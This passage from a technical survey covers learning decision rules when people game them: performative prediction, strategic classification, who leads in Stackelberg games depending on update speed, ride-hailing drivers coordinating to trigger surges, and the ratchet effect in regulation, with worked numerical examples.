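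In Dong and colleagues' model, only people with the bad label, such as spammers, game the rule. When an honest sender arrives, the rule-maker can calculate the slope of the loss exactly. If nobody games the rule, regret (the total excess loss) over n rounds grows like √n. If a fixed share of people do, the bound on regret grows like √d·n^(3/4), where d is the number of features, so halving the average excess loss takes 16 times as many rounds.

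Adjusting a rule in small steps that lower the loss reliably finds the best rule only if the loss is convex, with a single valley. Dong and colleagues prove that two standard losses are convex when the cost of gaming is a convex function of the change and grows more than proportionally with its size, as squared distance does. Miller and colleagues instead place conditions on the data. In general, they can guarantee convexity only if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and a further technical condition holds. But when the rule only shifts the data in proportion to its weights, the loss can be convex however strongly people respond.

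### Learning the response first

Miller and colleagues estimate how people respond to a rule, whereas nudging leaves that response unmodeled. Their rule-maker deploys many random rules and fits a straight-line relation between a rule's weights and the shift in the data. It then collects unmanipulated data by deploying a rule with all weights at zero, which nobody has a reason to game. From the fitted relation and the unmanipulated data, it can simulate the data that any rule would produce, and it picks the rule that does best in the simulation.

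In the score example, the rule-maker needs to test only two rules. The average score is 0 under a weight of 0 and 1 under a weight of 1, so people add one unit of inflation per unit of weight. The rule-maker can then calculate that 0.590 is the best weight without trying it.

This method needs on the order of d/Δ samples to get within Δ of the lowest possible loss, while general methods that use only the observed loss need about d²/Δ². With ten weights and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 samples against 1,000,000, ignoring constants. In a simulation of credit scoring, a few thousand samples were enough for the two-stage method, while a nudging method had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants shifted their features exactly in proportion to the weights, which is the form of response the two-stage method assumes.

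A wrong assumption can lead the rule-maker to choose a much worse rule. Suppose that in the score example people must pay a fixed 0.245 before they can game, perhaps to hire an adviser. Gaming gains them θ²/2, so they do it only if the weight θ is above 0.7. Tests at 0 and 1 give the same averages as before, so the rule-maker again chooses 0.590. Nobody games at that weight, and the loss is 0.084, but a weight of 0.7 would have reduced it to 0.045. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) separates this kind of error, which remains however much data the rule-maker collects, from the statistical error that more data removes. Here the rule-maker could at least notice that the inflation it predicted at 0.590 never appeared.

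Miller and colleagues' algorithm also needs more rules than most lenders could publish. It uses a new random rule for each person, which could mean thousands of scorecards. If applicants respond linearly to the rule, a lender could use fewer rules and test each on more applicants, but it would still need at least as many different rules as a scorecard has weights.

### Ruling out rules without trying them

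Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, make a weaker assumption, that the data change by at most ε when the rule moves by 1. After deploying θ, the rule-maker has the data D(θ) and can calculate how any other rule θ′ would have done on them. The data that θ′ itself would produce can't be very different, so

|PR(θ′) − loss of θ′ on D(θ)| ≤ Lε × (distance from θ to θ′),

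where L again limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. This gives every untried rule a best case and a worst case. The rule-maker discards any rule whose best case is worse than some other rule's worst case.

A slightly sharper version of this step works well in the score example. Suppose the rule-maker knows only that inflation changes by at most 1 when the weight changes by 1. It tries a weight of 0.5 and sees inflation of 0.5. The best case at a weight of 0.2 is inflation of 0.2, for a loss of 0.32. That is worse than the worst case at 0.59, which is inflation of 0.59, for a loss of 0.145. This rules out 0.2, and the same comparison rules out every weight below about 0.52. The rule-maker then tries 0.8 and sees inflation of 0.8. That is the largest rise the limit allows, so inflation must equal the weight everywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, and the rule-maker can calculate that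 0.59 is best. The search ends this quickly because people respond exactly at the assumed limit.

Jagadeesan and colleagues' method does not need a convex loss, but it requires knowing ε, and past records give only a lower bound on it. A rule-maker may permanently discard the best rule if its guess is too low, and will search for a long time if its guess is too high. Because the method assumes little, its guarantee is also weak, with a regret bound that grows like T^((d+1)/(d+2)) over T rounds. Here d is an effective dimension, which is at most the number of weights and is smaller when few rules are close to optimal.

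| Method | What it assumes | Rounds needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging (Dong and colleagues) | gaming costs that make the loss convex | 16 times as many |
| Fitting the response first (Miller and colleagues) | a straight-line response and a smooth, strongly convex loss | twice as many |
| Ruling out by bounds (Jagadeesan and colleagues), d = 10 | a known limit on how fast the data change | about 4,000 times as many |

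The last column follows from worst-case guarantees, and an actual search may go faster.

### When past data favour the worse rule

Many organisations skip the search and score candidate rules against past data. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Grinding the Space*, show how badly this can go. Their example, motivated by spam filtering, has two rules, A and B, with these error rates:

| | On data produced under A | On data produced under B |
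|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 20% | 90% |
| Rule B | 5% | 25% |

Rule A is better than rule B because it gets 20% of cases wrong when in force, while B gets 25% wrong. But if a regulator using A tests B on its records, B appears to get only 5% wrong. The regulator switches to B, and errors rise to 25%. If it then tests A on the new records, A appears to get 90% wrong, so the regulator keeps B.

The figures are misleading because people adapt their messages to the rule in force. Three quarters of the messages are legitimate but, unedited, fall just short of A's standard. Their senders make a small edit to pass under A but don't need to under B, so A seems to reject all of these messages when it is tested on B's records. A fifth of the messages are spam that gets past whichever rule is in force. Spammers make the edits needed to pass B only when B is in force, so B seems to catch this spam when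 it is tested on A's records.

Each round under A adds 0.15 to the rule-maker's ordinary regret, because B looks better by that much on the same data. Each round under B adds 0.05 to the rule-maker's Stackelberg regret. In this example, keeping either kind of regret low therefore makes the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner with low ordinary regret will use B almost all the time. The regulator should instead compare the rules' error rates during the periods when each was in force.

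Past data are still good evidence about some rules. Chen and colleagues assume that people can move their features by at most some distance δ. A person's true features are then within δ of the reported ones, and whatever they would report under another rule is within 2δ of them. If another rule's dividing line is more than 2δ from the reported features, the rule-maker knows how the person would have been classified under that rule. In the lending example with a single bar, applicants could fake up to 50 points, so someone who reports 640 has a true score between 590 and 640. They would pass any bar up to 640, since their report shows they can reach it, and fail any bar above 690. The lender has to guess only for bars between 640 and 690.

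Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Grinder, uses this to learn about many rules from each response. It handles yes-or-no rules, where nudging fails because a tiny change in the rule can flip a person from failing to passing. Its Stackelberg regret grows roughly as √T times a factor that depends on how finely people's responses divide the space of rules. That factor can become so large that the bound guarantees nothing, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the dependence entirely.

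### Counting mistakes

Suppose the rule-maker has a list of candidate rules, one of which would never err once people had responded to it. When people don't game the rules, the standard "halving" method decides each case by a majority vote of the remaining candidates, then discards those that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so with 1,000 candidates the method makes fewer than ten mistakes.

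Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, show that the same method can err forever when applicants game the rule. Suppose a qualified applicant can alter her profile in ten ways, and each of ten candidate rules accepts a different one of the altered profiles and nothing else. Any of these rules alone would accept her, because she would make the change it requires. In a majority vote, each altered profile gets only one vote in ten, so she is rejected whichever change she makes. The rule-maker learns nothing from the mistake, because none of the ten rules would have made it, and will reject her again if she comes back.

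The remedy is to accept a profile when at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidate rules accept it, where Δ is the largest number of changes open to any one person. Each mistake then removes at least that share of the remaining rules, which limits total mistakes to (Δ + 2) times the natural logarithm of the original number of rules. With ten possible changes and 1,000 candidate rules, that is at most 82 mistakes. The rule-maker has to know which changes people can make, or at least have a list of changes that includes them all. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes. If no candidate rule is perfect, a deterministic learner can do much worse, because an adversary who chooses the applicants can make it wrong about every one of them while the best rule errs on at most one in Δ.

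Choosing rules at random can solve this, but the timing matters. If people respond to the probabilities and the rule-maker draws the rule afterwards, it may still make at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best candidate. If it draws the rule first and shows it to the applicant, its average excess of mistakes over the best candidate falls to zero. Whoever decides which applicants turn up must not be able to predict the draw, but the applicants should see the result, so that they respond to the rule as they would if it were permanent. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) adds that random learners can outperform deterministic ones by more than any constant factor, whereas without gaming the factor is never more than two.

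Ahmadi and colleagues speed up learning by accepting everybody in a small, randomly chosen share of rounds. Nobody has a reason to game in those rounds, so the rule-maker sees true features and can work out how every candidate rule would have done. With 1,000 candidate rules and a million applicants, their method accepts about 19,000 people this way and has regret of order T^(2/3), provided the order of applicants does not depend on what the rule-maker does. Against an adversary who adapts to the rule-maker, their bound was of order T^(3/4). Hutton (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, has since lowered that bound to √(T log |H|), where |H| is the number of candidate rules. Ignoring constants, this reduces the bound from 67,000 extra mistakes in a million to about 2,600, and the new rate matches the usual one for learning without gaming.

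Shen and colleagues also limit how often people game. They assume that a gap separates the true features of qualified and unqualified people, and that the rule-maker knows the cost of gaming. Their main algorithm corrects each reported profile for likely gaming once it learns the true label, then draws the dividing line that leaves the widest margin. It makes only a finite number of mistakes and faces only a finite number of manipulations. In the lending example, a gap with no true scores between 600 and 650 would put a bar at 650 out of reach for unqualified applicants, and qualified ones would have no need to fake. Shen and colleagues also show by example that these limits can fail without any one of their assumptions, and that an older method, the strategic perceptron, can face manipulation forever.

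All these mistake bounds assume that the rule-maker learns everybody's true label, including the labels of people it rejected. A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it would learn more slowly than the bounds suggest.

### Experimenting on real people

An applicant who fails because of a small random change to the rule has a fair complaint, and such changes may be illegal where the law requires an authority to treat like cases alike. Experiments are also slow. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that borrowers may take years to change their finances before they reapply. A lender whose rule has ten weights, and who tested one version a year, would need a decade to fit even a straight-line response. The lender could test different rules in different regions at once, but applicants in one region might respond to what they hear about the rule in another.

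The variation may already exist, because the rule has changed over the years or because branches have used different ones. Records from a single model are rarely enough, since that model always gave the same prediction for the same kind of person. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that researchers have found conditions under which such records suffice, but only where predictions change people's outcomes and not their features. That may be true of a school that gives extra help to pupils with poor predictions, but it is not true of borrowers who rework their applications.

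A rule-maker can also plan for error in its best guess of the response map. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Xue and Sun for choosing the rule with the least bad worst case across all response maps within a set distance of that guess. The rule-maker still needs a reasonable first guess and must decide how wrong it might be.

Ahmadi and colleagues' rounds of accepting everyone put most of the burden of the experiment on the rule-maker. That might suit a lender who can absorb some bad loans, but a food inspector can't pass every kitchen. The rounds also work only if applicants know in advance that everyone will pass, because otherwise they will already have gamed the rule by the time they find out.

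The rule-maker can instead keep its stable rule and not search. In the score example with λ = 1, the optimal rule would reduce its loss by only 0.014 a round. Testing a weight of 1 for a single round adds 0.34 to the loss, which takes 24 rounds of the better rule to make up. Testing 0.5 adds no loss, because that weight does slightly better than the stable one, but the rule-maker cannot know this before it tries.

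## Who ends up leading, the faster party or the slower one?

Most of the search methods above assume that people have finished responding to a rule by the time the rule-maker measures its loss, which makes the rule-maker the leader. Zrnic and colleagues drop this assumption and let both sides learn over time. The order of play then depends on how often each side updates compared with the other. They call a rule-maker proactive if it updates more slowly than people adapt, and reactive if it updates faster. A college that rewrites its admission criteria once a decade is proactive, because many years of applicants adapt to each version. The spam filter from the first section is reactive, because it retrains far more often than spammers rewrite their emails.

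### Why the slower party leads

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower party moves once, and the faster party then moves τ times. If τ is large, the faster party reaches its best response before the slower one moves again. The slower party therefore gets a leader's payoff, the one that results when the other side best-responds to its move. This is true even if the slower party chooses badly or doesn't realise that it is leading.

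A reactive rule-maker can't commit to a rule, even though it may look like the stronger party. It will replace today's rule as soon as people's behaviour changes, so people have no reason to treat that rule as fixed.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that a proactive rule-maker converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads. The rule-maker uses the nudging method from the previous section, with one nudge per epoch. The theorem has three main assumptions.

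- People are no-regret learners. While a rule stays in place, their average loss approaches that of the best single action against it.
- The speeds are far enough apart. Strictly, the result holds in the limit as τ grows without bound.
- The rule-maker's Stackelberg risk, which is its loss once people have responded, is convex and does not change abruptly with the rule.

The total excess loss over T epochs then grows at most like √d·T^(3/4), where d is the number of weights. If people have not finished responding when an epoch ends, the bound gains a term proportional to how far they still are from their best response. The same growth rate can still hold if people improve their behaviour in small downhill steps and start each epoch where they ended the last. About 22 steps per epoch are enough if their loss curves at most ten times as sharply in one direction as in another and they take the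 largest steps the theorem allows.

When the rule-maker is reactive, play converges on average to the equilibrium in which people lead, though the theorem gives no rate. This requires the rule-maker to reach its best fit between any two moves by the people, and people's actions to depend continuously on what they have seen. It also requires people's average Stackelberg regret to shrink to zero, which is more demanding than the condition on ordinary regret above. People have to learn how their own behaviour changes the rule, whereas against a proactive rule-maker they only have to learn what works under a fixed rule.

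Ratto, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium*, find the same effect with a method from control engineering. Each of two parties repeatedly makes small changes to its own setting and moves it in whichever direction lowers its own cost. In one example, the first party's cost is ½x₁² + 2x₁x₂, and the second party wants x₂ to equal 2x₁ − 1.5. When the two adapt at similar speeds, they end up near the Nash equilibrium, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.3, where the first party's cost is −0.18. When the second party adapts much faster, they end up near the Stackelberg equilibrium, at x₁ = 0.33 and x₂ = −0.83. There the first party, now the slower one, leads, and its cost falls to −0.5.

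Their proof requires a separation of speeds that grows as the exponential of an exponential when the tolerated error shrinks. In the simulation, a wobble about 70 times as fast and a much stronger reaction to it were enough. Some designers of learning software now set speeds this way on purpose. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the network that interprets the program's surroundings learns faster than the network that chooses actions, so that the slower network leads.

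### Why both sides may want the people to lead

A leader can always commit to its Nash action, so leading is never worse than the Nash equilibrium if the follower has a single best response. Following can be even better than leading. Zrnic and colleagues show this in a regression much like the score example, except that gaming is free up to a budget B. The example here uses B = 2, a true coefficient of 1 and no noise in the outcome.

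If the rule-maker leads, people add the full 2 to their scores under any positive weight. The best weight is then 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. The rule-maker loses 0.40, and people raise their predictions by 0.2 × 2 = 0.40.

If people lead and add μ, the rule-maker responds with a weight of 1/(1 + μ²), so the predictions for them rise by μ/(1 + μ²). This rise is largest at μ = 1, half of what they could add. The weight is then 0.5, people gain 0.50, and the rule-maker loses only 0.25. People who lead hold back because the rule-maker gives the score less weight the more they game it. With a budget of 1 or less, they would use all of it whether they led or followed, so the two equilibria would be the same.

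The score example with λ = 0.25 gives a larger gap.

| | Weight | Inflation | Rule-maker's loss | People's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker leads | 0.282 | 1.13 | 0.308 | 0.159 |
| Neither leads (Nash) | 0.345 | 1.38 | 0.328 | 0.238 |
| People lead | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.178 | 0.410 |

Neither model has a constant term, but adding one does not overturn the result. A reactive rule-maker with a constant would subtract whatever everybody added, so people acting together would gain nothing from gaming and would stop. The rule-maker would predict perfectly whether it led or reacted. If it led, though, each person would spend 2 on inflation that the constant then removed, because anyone who didn't inflate would get too low a prediction.

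Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression when only people with the bad label can game, again within a budget. When these people follow, they use the whole budget to raise their predictions, which is the worst they can do to the rule-maker. If they lead, they can do no more harm than that, and the rule-maker can fit its rule to what they did, so it can't lose by following. The people can't lose by leading either, because they could still use the whole budget, and the rule-maker's best fit would then be the same rule it would have chosen as leader.

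In their simulations of logistic regression, the slower party nudged its strategy and the faster one took ordinary gradient steps, for 50,000 epochs of 200 steps each. With a budget of 2, and 10% or 50% of the population having the good label, both sides did clearly better when people led. The gap vanished when 90% had the good label, because few people were then able to game. With a budget of 1, there was no gap for any mix of labels. A second set of simulations replaced the budget with a cost λ. The gap was clear at λ = 1, shrank as λ rose, and disappeared at λ = 20 with 90% good labels. So the order of play matters most when gaming is easy and many people can do it. The simulations support the theory's long-run predictions but don't show that these would be borne out within a human lifetime. If people changed their behaviour once a week, 50,000 epochs would take about 960 years.

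The shared benefit also depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, following is never worse than leading, so the two sides can't both gain from the same change of order. Ratto and colleagues also simulate the Fish War, a textbook game in which two countries fish from one stock. When the countries adapt at similar speeds, they consume 0.3 and 0.9. When the second country adapts much faster, the first one leads and consumes 1.19, and the second consumes 0.02. Zrnic and colleagues study only linear and logistic regression where people have simple goals, and they leave open when the result holds more generally.

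### Drivers who log off together

Zrnic and colleagues' main example of people taking the lead is ride-hailing drivers who log off together to raise fares. According to a 2017 summary from the University of Warwick, Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on a drivers' forum. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote. When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) list gaming the system as one of several ways drivers regain autonomy from the software that manages them.

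The drivers anticipate the algorithm's reaction, but the case fits the theory only in part. In the theory, a leader keeps to its action and collects its payoff after the other side responds, but a driver who stays offline earns nothing. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) explains that drivers profit by logging back on and accepting a passenger before the algorithm lowers the fare. If the platform adjusted fares instantly, they would gain nothing, so they are exploiting the delay in its response as well as the response itself.

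Schröder and colleagues also work out when a driver would want to join in. Two drivers compete for an average of D customers, where D is between 1 and 2. If only one logs off, the other is sure of a customer, and the one who logged off gets only the leftover demand. If both log off, the fare rises further, and they share the customers when they return. Suppose the base fare is $10 and the surge adds at most $5, in proportion to the share of demand that online drivers can't serve. A driver's expected earnings are as follows:

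| Demand D | Both stay on | Off while the other stays on | On while the other goes off | Both go off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $2.17 | $10.83 | $9.00 |
| 1.65 | $8.25 | $7.78 | $11.97 | $12.38 |
| 1.9 | $9.50 | $11.13 | $12.37 | $14.25 |

At low demand, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if both logged off, but each does better by staying on, whatever the other does. At D = 1.65, logging off is worthwhile only for a driver who expects the other to do the same, which is why a forum helps. At high demand, logging off is worthwhile whatever the other does, so the drivers need no agreement. If customers give up when fares rise, logging off becomes riskier and is worthwhile in fewer situations.

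To look for such surges, the researchers recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas during May and June 2019. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, where the news had reported switch-offs, fares surged repeatedly in the evening with no apparent link to the number of passengers landing. Prices followed a similar pattern at places in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. The researchers could not see how many drivers were online, so their evidence is indirect for places without reported switch-offs, and they consider artificial shortages there likely but not proven.

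### When thousands of people act separately

Zrnic and colleagues use a single μ to describe everyone's behaviour, in both their theorems and simulations. This assumes that people act together, which real applicants seldom do. In the score example with λ = 0.25, people who lead agree to add 0.74 each, and each gains 0.410. But one person's score has almost no effect on the weight, so anyone who breaks the agreement can take the weight of 0.644 as given, add 2.58 and gain 0.830. The agreement collapses if everyone reasons this way.

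When a rule-maker reacts quickly to people who act separately, it gives up the lead, but nobody else takes it. If people adjust gradually, play settles at the Nash equilibrium, where the rule-maker loses 0.328, compared with 0.308 if it had updated slowly and led. In the budget model with B = 2, reacting quickly doesn't help the rule-maker either. Separate people add the full 2, and the rule-maker loses 0.40, the same as when it leads.

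If people instead jump to their best response to the last weight they saw, the weight cycles between 0.933 and 0.067, as it did under repeated retraining. A reactive rule-maker loses less in this cycle because it refits soon after each jump. Its average loss is 0.25, ignoring the short time before each refit. People game the score hardest just before its weight drops and lose 0.625 on average, so they have good reason to stop jumping.

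When a share of the population acts as one body and anticipates the rule-maker's reaction, while everyone else takes the weight as given, the results fall between those for a fully organised population and an unorganised one.

| Share organised | Rule-maker's loss | Members' net gain | Outsiders' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | – | 0.238 |
| Half | 0.315 | 0.256 | 0.273 |
| 90% | 0.262 | 0.329 | 0.453 |
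| Everyone | 0.178 | 0.410 | – |

People outside an organised group always do better than its members, because they benefit from a more trusted score without holding back themselves. About six in ten people have to organise before the rule-maker does better by reacting fast than by leading. A single large firm that submits thousands of applications could easily act as one body, but a population of borrowers probably could not.

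Recent work on algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate their data to influence a learning system, reports similar obstacles. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the classical problems that reappear in this setting. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) points out that real campaigns have usually split into several groups that differ in size, strategy and goals. Its theory covers groups that try to plant associations in a classifier, and it finds that the result is affected by both the groups' sizes and how well their goals align.

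A proactive rule-maker can lead even when the people it regulates are not organised. *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing* (2025) studies an authority that sets incentives, such as prices, for many separate followers and sees only the resulting cost to society. Its algorithm approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium if the followers best-respond to each set of incentives and the cost varies smoothly enough.

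### Choosing a speed

A rule-maker has to know how fast people adapt before it can choose its role. Zrnic and colleagues suggest that large platforms can tell from how quickly their data shift. But data also shift for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as seasons and market changes, and a platform could mistake the effects of a recession for people adapting to its rule. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models such data as a mixture in which a share 1 − α responds to the rule and a share α changes on its own.

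In their model, outside change has two opposite effects on retraining. When a constant share α of the data ignores the rule, the feedback is weaker, and the limit on people's sensitivity rises from γ/β to γ/((1 − α)β). If half the data ignore the rule, people can respond twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. But outside change also moves the stable rule, and the bound on the rule-maker's excess loss grows with the total distance that rule moves. This is a problem for a proactive rule-maker, which has to leave each rule in place while people respond, because the rule may go out of date in the meantime.

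Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of a change in navigation advice, but borrowers, as the previous section noted, may need years. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for a rule-maker that has to learn from real responses this slow. People subject to the same rule also adapt at different speeds. A lender that updates its score every year may lead the applicants who adapt quickly because they pay for advice, and follow those who learn more slowly by word of mouth.

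If the two speeds are similar, neither convergence theorem applies. In that case, Ratto and colleagues' procedure reached the Nash equilibrium, which is the worst of the three outcomes for the rule-maker in the score example. Other learning methods need not settle there. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) replaces best-responding applicants with ones who are still learning, and finds cases where the rule-maker could keep making mistakes forever even though one of its candidate rules is perfect. Ordinary regret also describes such applicants poorly, because the changes they can make to their features may differ from one arrival to the next. The kind of learner matters even when the speeds are clearly separated, because *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that a leader can't learn to steer every no-regret learner to the Stackelberg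 equilibrium.

People may choose their speed too. In the score example this causes no conflict, because people want to lead and the rule-maker is better off following, as long as the people act together. If both sides prefer to lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, and Zrnic and colleagues note that this might prevent any interaction.

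## Can a patient regulated party mislead a learning rule-maker?

A rule-maker that learns from people's behaviour gives them a reason to change it, even if doing so leaves them worse off today. A factory manager who beats this year's target can expect a tougher one next year, and so may choose to fall just short. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Most of the people in the previous sections did whatever served them best under the current rule, or were still learning what that was, whereas this manager is patient and uses today's behaviour to influence future rules.

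### Holding back to keep the target low

In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) called setting targets from current performance an almost universal feature of economic planning. In his model, a firm weighs bonuses now against harder targets later. Suppose a manager earns $1 for each unit above the target, and next year's target rises by half of any excess. One extra unit earns $1 today, but it raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. If the manager values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the lost bonuses are worth 82 cents today, so the extra unit gains only 18 cents, and a manager who doesn't discount the future gains nothing from it.

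A planner could promise to keep the target unchanged, but would be tempted to break the promise after learning what the firm can do. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, therefore assume that the planner cannot commit to how it will revise its scheme. Tirole and Laffont (1988) study a two-period version in which each contract is short-term and the firm may quit before the second one.

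Suppose a firm's costs are $100 a year unless its managers make an effort that lowers them to $80. The effort costs an efficient firm $8 a year and an inefficient one $30, so only an efficient firm should make it. The regulator needs the service whichever type the firm is, and it can see the firm's costs but not its effort or type. It pays $100 for the first year and then sets a price for the next two years, after which the relationship ends.

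If an efficient firm cuts its costs at once, it makes $12 in the first year. The regulator then knows the firm is efficient and pays it $88 a year, which leaves no profit. If the firm instead leaves its costs at $100 for the first year, it looks inefficient, and the regulator keeps paying $100. The firm then cuts its costs and makes $12 in each of the two remaining years. Hiding its ability therefore earns the firm $24 over the three years instead of $12.

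The regulator could try to pay an efficient firm to reveal that it is efficient. It would have to leave that firm at least $24 in the first year, by paying $112 to any firm with costs of $80. But an inefficient firm would then make the effort too, because it could collect $112, spend $80 on costs and $30 on effort, and quit with a profit of $2. Both types would accept the offer, so the regulator still couldn't tell them apart.

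The risk that other parties will stop sharing information can restrain a rule-maker that cannot commit to its promises. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) models a principal who deals with several agents, all of whom see when it changes a contract's terms. Once it breaks a promise to one agent, the others stop revealing anything. If everyone is patient enough, the agents either never reveal their types or all reveal them one after another. A regulator of ten water companies may therefore have more reason to keep its word than the regulator of a single company.

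Competition among rule-makers can also help. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back substantially without competition in the labour market, but hardly at all when there was competition, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This is good evidence that the ratchet effect is real and that an alternative employer weakens it. Competition is less likely to help a utility, which usually has only one regulator and can't move its network elsewhere.

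### Price caps and regulatory lag

A regulator can weaken the ratchet by fixing a price for several years. Under a price cap, a utility may charge up to a set price until the next review, often five years away, and it keeps whatever it saves in the meantime. The delay between a change in costs and the matching change in price is called regulatory lag. In the example above, a regulator that fixed the price at $100 for all three years would pay $300, the same as when the firm hides its ability. But an efficient firm would cut its costs immediately and make $36 instead of $24.

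The ratchet returns as the review approaches. Suppose the regulator resets a firm's price cap every five years, and the firm finds a way to save $1 million a year. If it makes the saving just after a review, it keeps $5 million. If it finds the saving a year before the next review, it keeps $1 million by acting at once, or $5 million by waiting until the new cap is in force. The firm may also have a reason to inflate its costs if the regulator bases the new cap on a single year, because each extra $1 million spent in that year brings back $5 million over the next five.

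The theory therefore predicts that costs rise before a review and fall after it, and a regulator can look for this pattern in a firm's accounts. The regulator can also remove much of the incentive to time costs this way. If it sets the cap from average costs over all five years, a firm that spends an extra $1 million in one year gets back only $1 million. If it lets the firm keep each saving for five years after making it, the firm gains nothing by waiting. A longer lag gives a stronger incentive to cut costs, but customers wait longer for lower prices. If profits grow large enough, the regulator may also come under pressure to reopen the cap early, and a firm that expects this will again hold back from cutting costs.

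### Making a patient party act almost myopically

A learning algorithm can use lag in the same way. Much of the research on learning in Stackelberg games avoids the problem by assuming that followers are myopic. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) still makes this assumption. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the follower plan ahead. In its model, the rule-maker announces its learning algorithm at the start and keeps to it. The regulated party knows the algorithm and works out how each of its responses will affect later rules.

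The regulated party discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a payoff t rounds from now is worth γᵗ times as much as the same payoff today. It may be impatient, or it may have a chance of 1 − γ of leaving after each round. Its effective horizon is

T_γ = 1/(1 − γ),

which is also the value today of receiving 1 in every round forever. With γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 rounds, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100.

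A seller is trying to find out how much a returning buyer will pay. The buyer values the good at 0.60, and the seller asks for 0.50, so a buyer who refuses gives up 0.10 today. If the seller reacts immediately and charges 0.25 from then on, the price cut is worth 2.25 today to a buyer with discount factor γ = 0.9, so refusing is well worth it. If the seller waits 66 rounds before acting on the refusal, the same cut is worth only 0.0024 today, so the buyer accepts the original price.

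The argument works for any game with payoffs between 0 and 1. If a response can't affect the rule for D rounds, everything the regulated party might gain from it later is worth at most

γᴰ/(1 − γ)

today. The party will never sacrifice more than this amount, so its behaviour is within that distance of a myopic best response. For γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings the limit below 0.01. For γ = 0.99, it takes 917 rounds, which is more than 17 years if each round lasts a week.

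A rule-maker can also limit how much each response affects its rule. Haghtalab and colleagues note that others have done this with differential privacy, which caps how much any one person's data can change an algorithm's output. A lender with many thousands of applicants already has some of this protection. A party that deals with the lender repeatedly and on a large scale is a greater risk. For classification, Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of a tutoring school that prepares many students for the same exam.

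A rule-maker can build in the delay in two main ways. The simpler is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, each learning only from its own rounds. The first copy handles round 1, round D + 1 and so on. The other is to collect responses in batches and update only between batches. Haghtalab and colleagues alternate between two copies of the batched algorithm so that every response waits for at least one full batch. With a single copy, the last response in a batch would affect the very next round. They prove that alternating at most doubles the regret. Both methods make the rule-maker the slower party, which also helps it to lead, as the previous section explained.

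### Learning from slightly wrong responses

Delay reduces the incentive to mislead but doesn't remove it. A buyer may still refuse a price that is only just worth paying, because the buyer gives up almost nothing by refusing. An ordinary binary search doesn't allow for such refusals. If the buyer refuses a price of 0.59, a seller using the search concludes that the buyer's value is below 0.59 and never tries a higher price again.

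Haghtalab and colleagues' seller leaves a margin for such errors. At first it knows only that the buyer's value is between 0 and 1. It asks for 0.50 and allows for an error of up to 0.25 either way, so a refusal shows only that the value is below 0.75. Each test removes a quarter of the remaining range, while an ordinary search removes half, so narrowing the range to 1% of its original width takes 17 tests instead of 7. Between tests, the seller charges a price safely below the range, which the buyer has no reason to refuse. The time between tests grows as the margin shrinks, because the seller needs more accurate answers.

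In classification, a response that is slightly off usually changes the rule-maker's loss only slightly. Security games are harder. A defender divides its guards among several targets, and an attacker sees the division and chooses where to strike. When two targets are almost equally attractive, the attacker loses almost nothing by switching between them, but the switch may greatly change the defender's loss.

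The method relies on the fact that, in the best defence that wastes no guards, every protected target is equally attractive to the attacker. If one were less attractive, the defender could remove some of its guards without inviting an attack there. So when the attacker strikes a target, the defender learns that the best defence gives that target roughly its current protection or more. The defender then raises its minimum for that target to slightly below the current level, to allow for a misleading attack. With n targets, the number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the best earlier method.

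### The price of delay

The table shows how regret grows over T rounds, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features.

| Problem | Myopic party | Patient party |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic classification | √d·T^(3/4) | T_γ^(1/4)·√d·T^(3/4) |
| Security game with n targets | n·log T | n·(log T + T_γ) |
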